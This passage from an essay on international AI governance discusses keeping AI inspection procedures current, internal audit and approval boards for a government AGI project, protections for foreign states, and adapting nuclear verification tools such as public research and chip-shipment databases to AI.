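The list of questions will also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change enough every 6 to 24 months to require new inspection procedures, whereas the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely hold. If every member has to approve each change, the inspector's questions will soon be outdated, but a member that can change the list alone can turn a narrow inspection into espionage. Letting several key-holders together add a temporary question, which lapses unless the full membership confirms it, would limit both problems.

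An audit tests whether the enforcer follows its own rules. For a government AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new models and wider permissions for existing ones. An audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team would examine the project from within. Staff could raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and each objection would have to be resolved, not just recorded. The project would also plan for the possibility that its own insiders try to seize power.

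These checks suit a country whose legislature and courts can resist the executive. They protect foreigners less, because a board answerable to Congress might find nothing wrong with a project that treated Americans fairly and everyone else badly. An international enforcer would need auditors from states that distrust it, and those auditors would need the right to see every search, every order and every case it dropped. It would also have to open its own data centres to the inspections it imposes on others.

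Some outside scrutiny could begin without anyone's consent. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed which of 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use could work for AI. She rates mandatory hardware inventories as hardly feasible for now, because no central body has the power to demand them. She rates a public database of research papers, company announcements, patents and chip shipments as much more feasible, since independent researchers could build one. Journalists and small states could use it to check some of an enforcer's accusations and track the growth of the enforcer's own computing power, but they would still need the enforcer's permission to learn what its models were doing.
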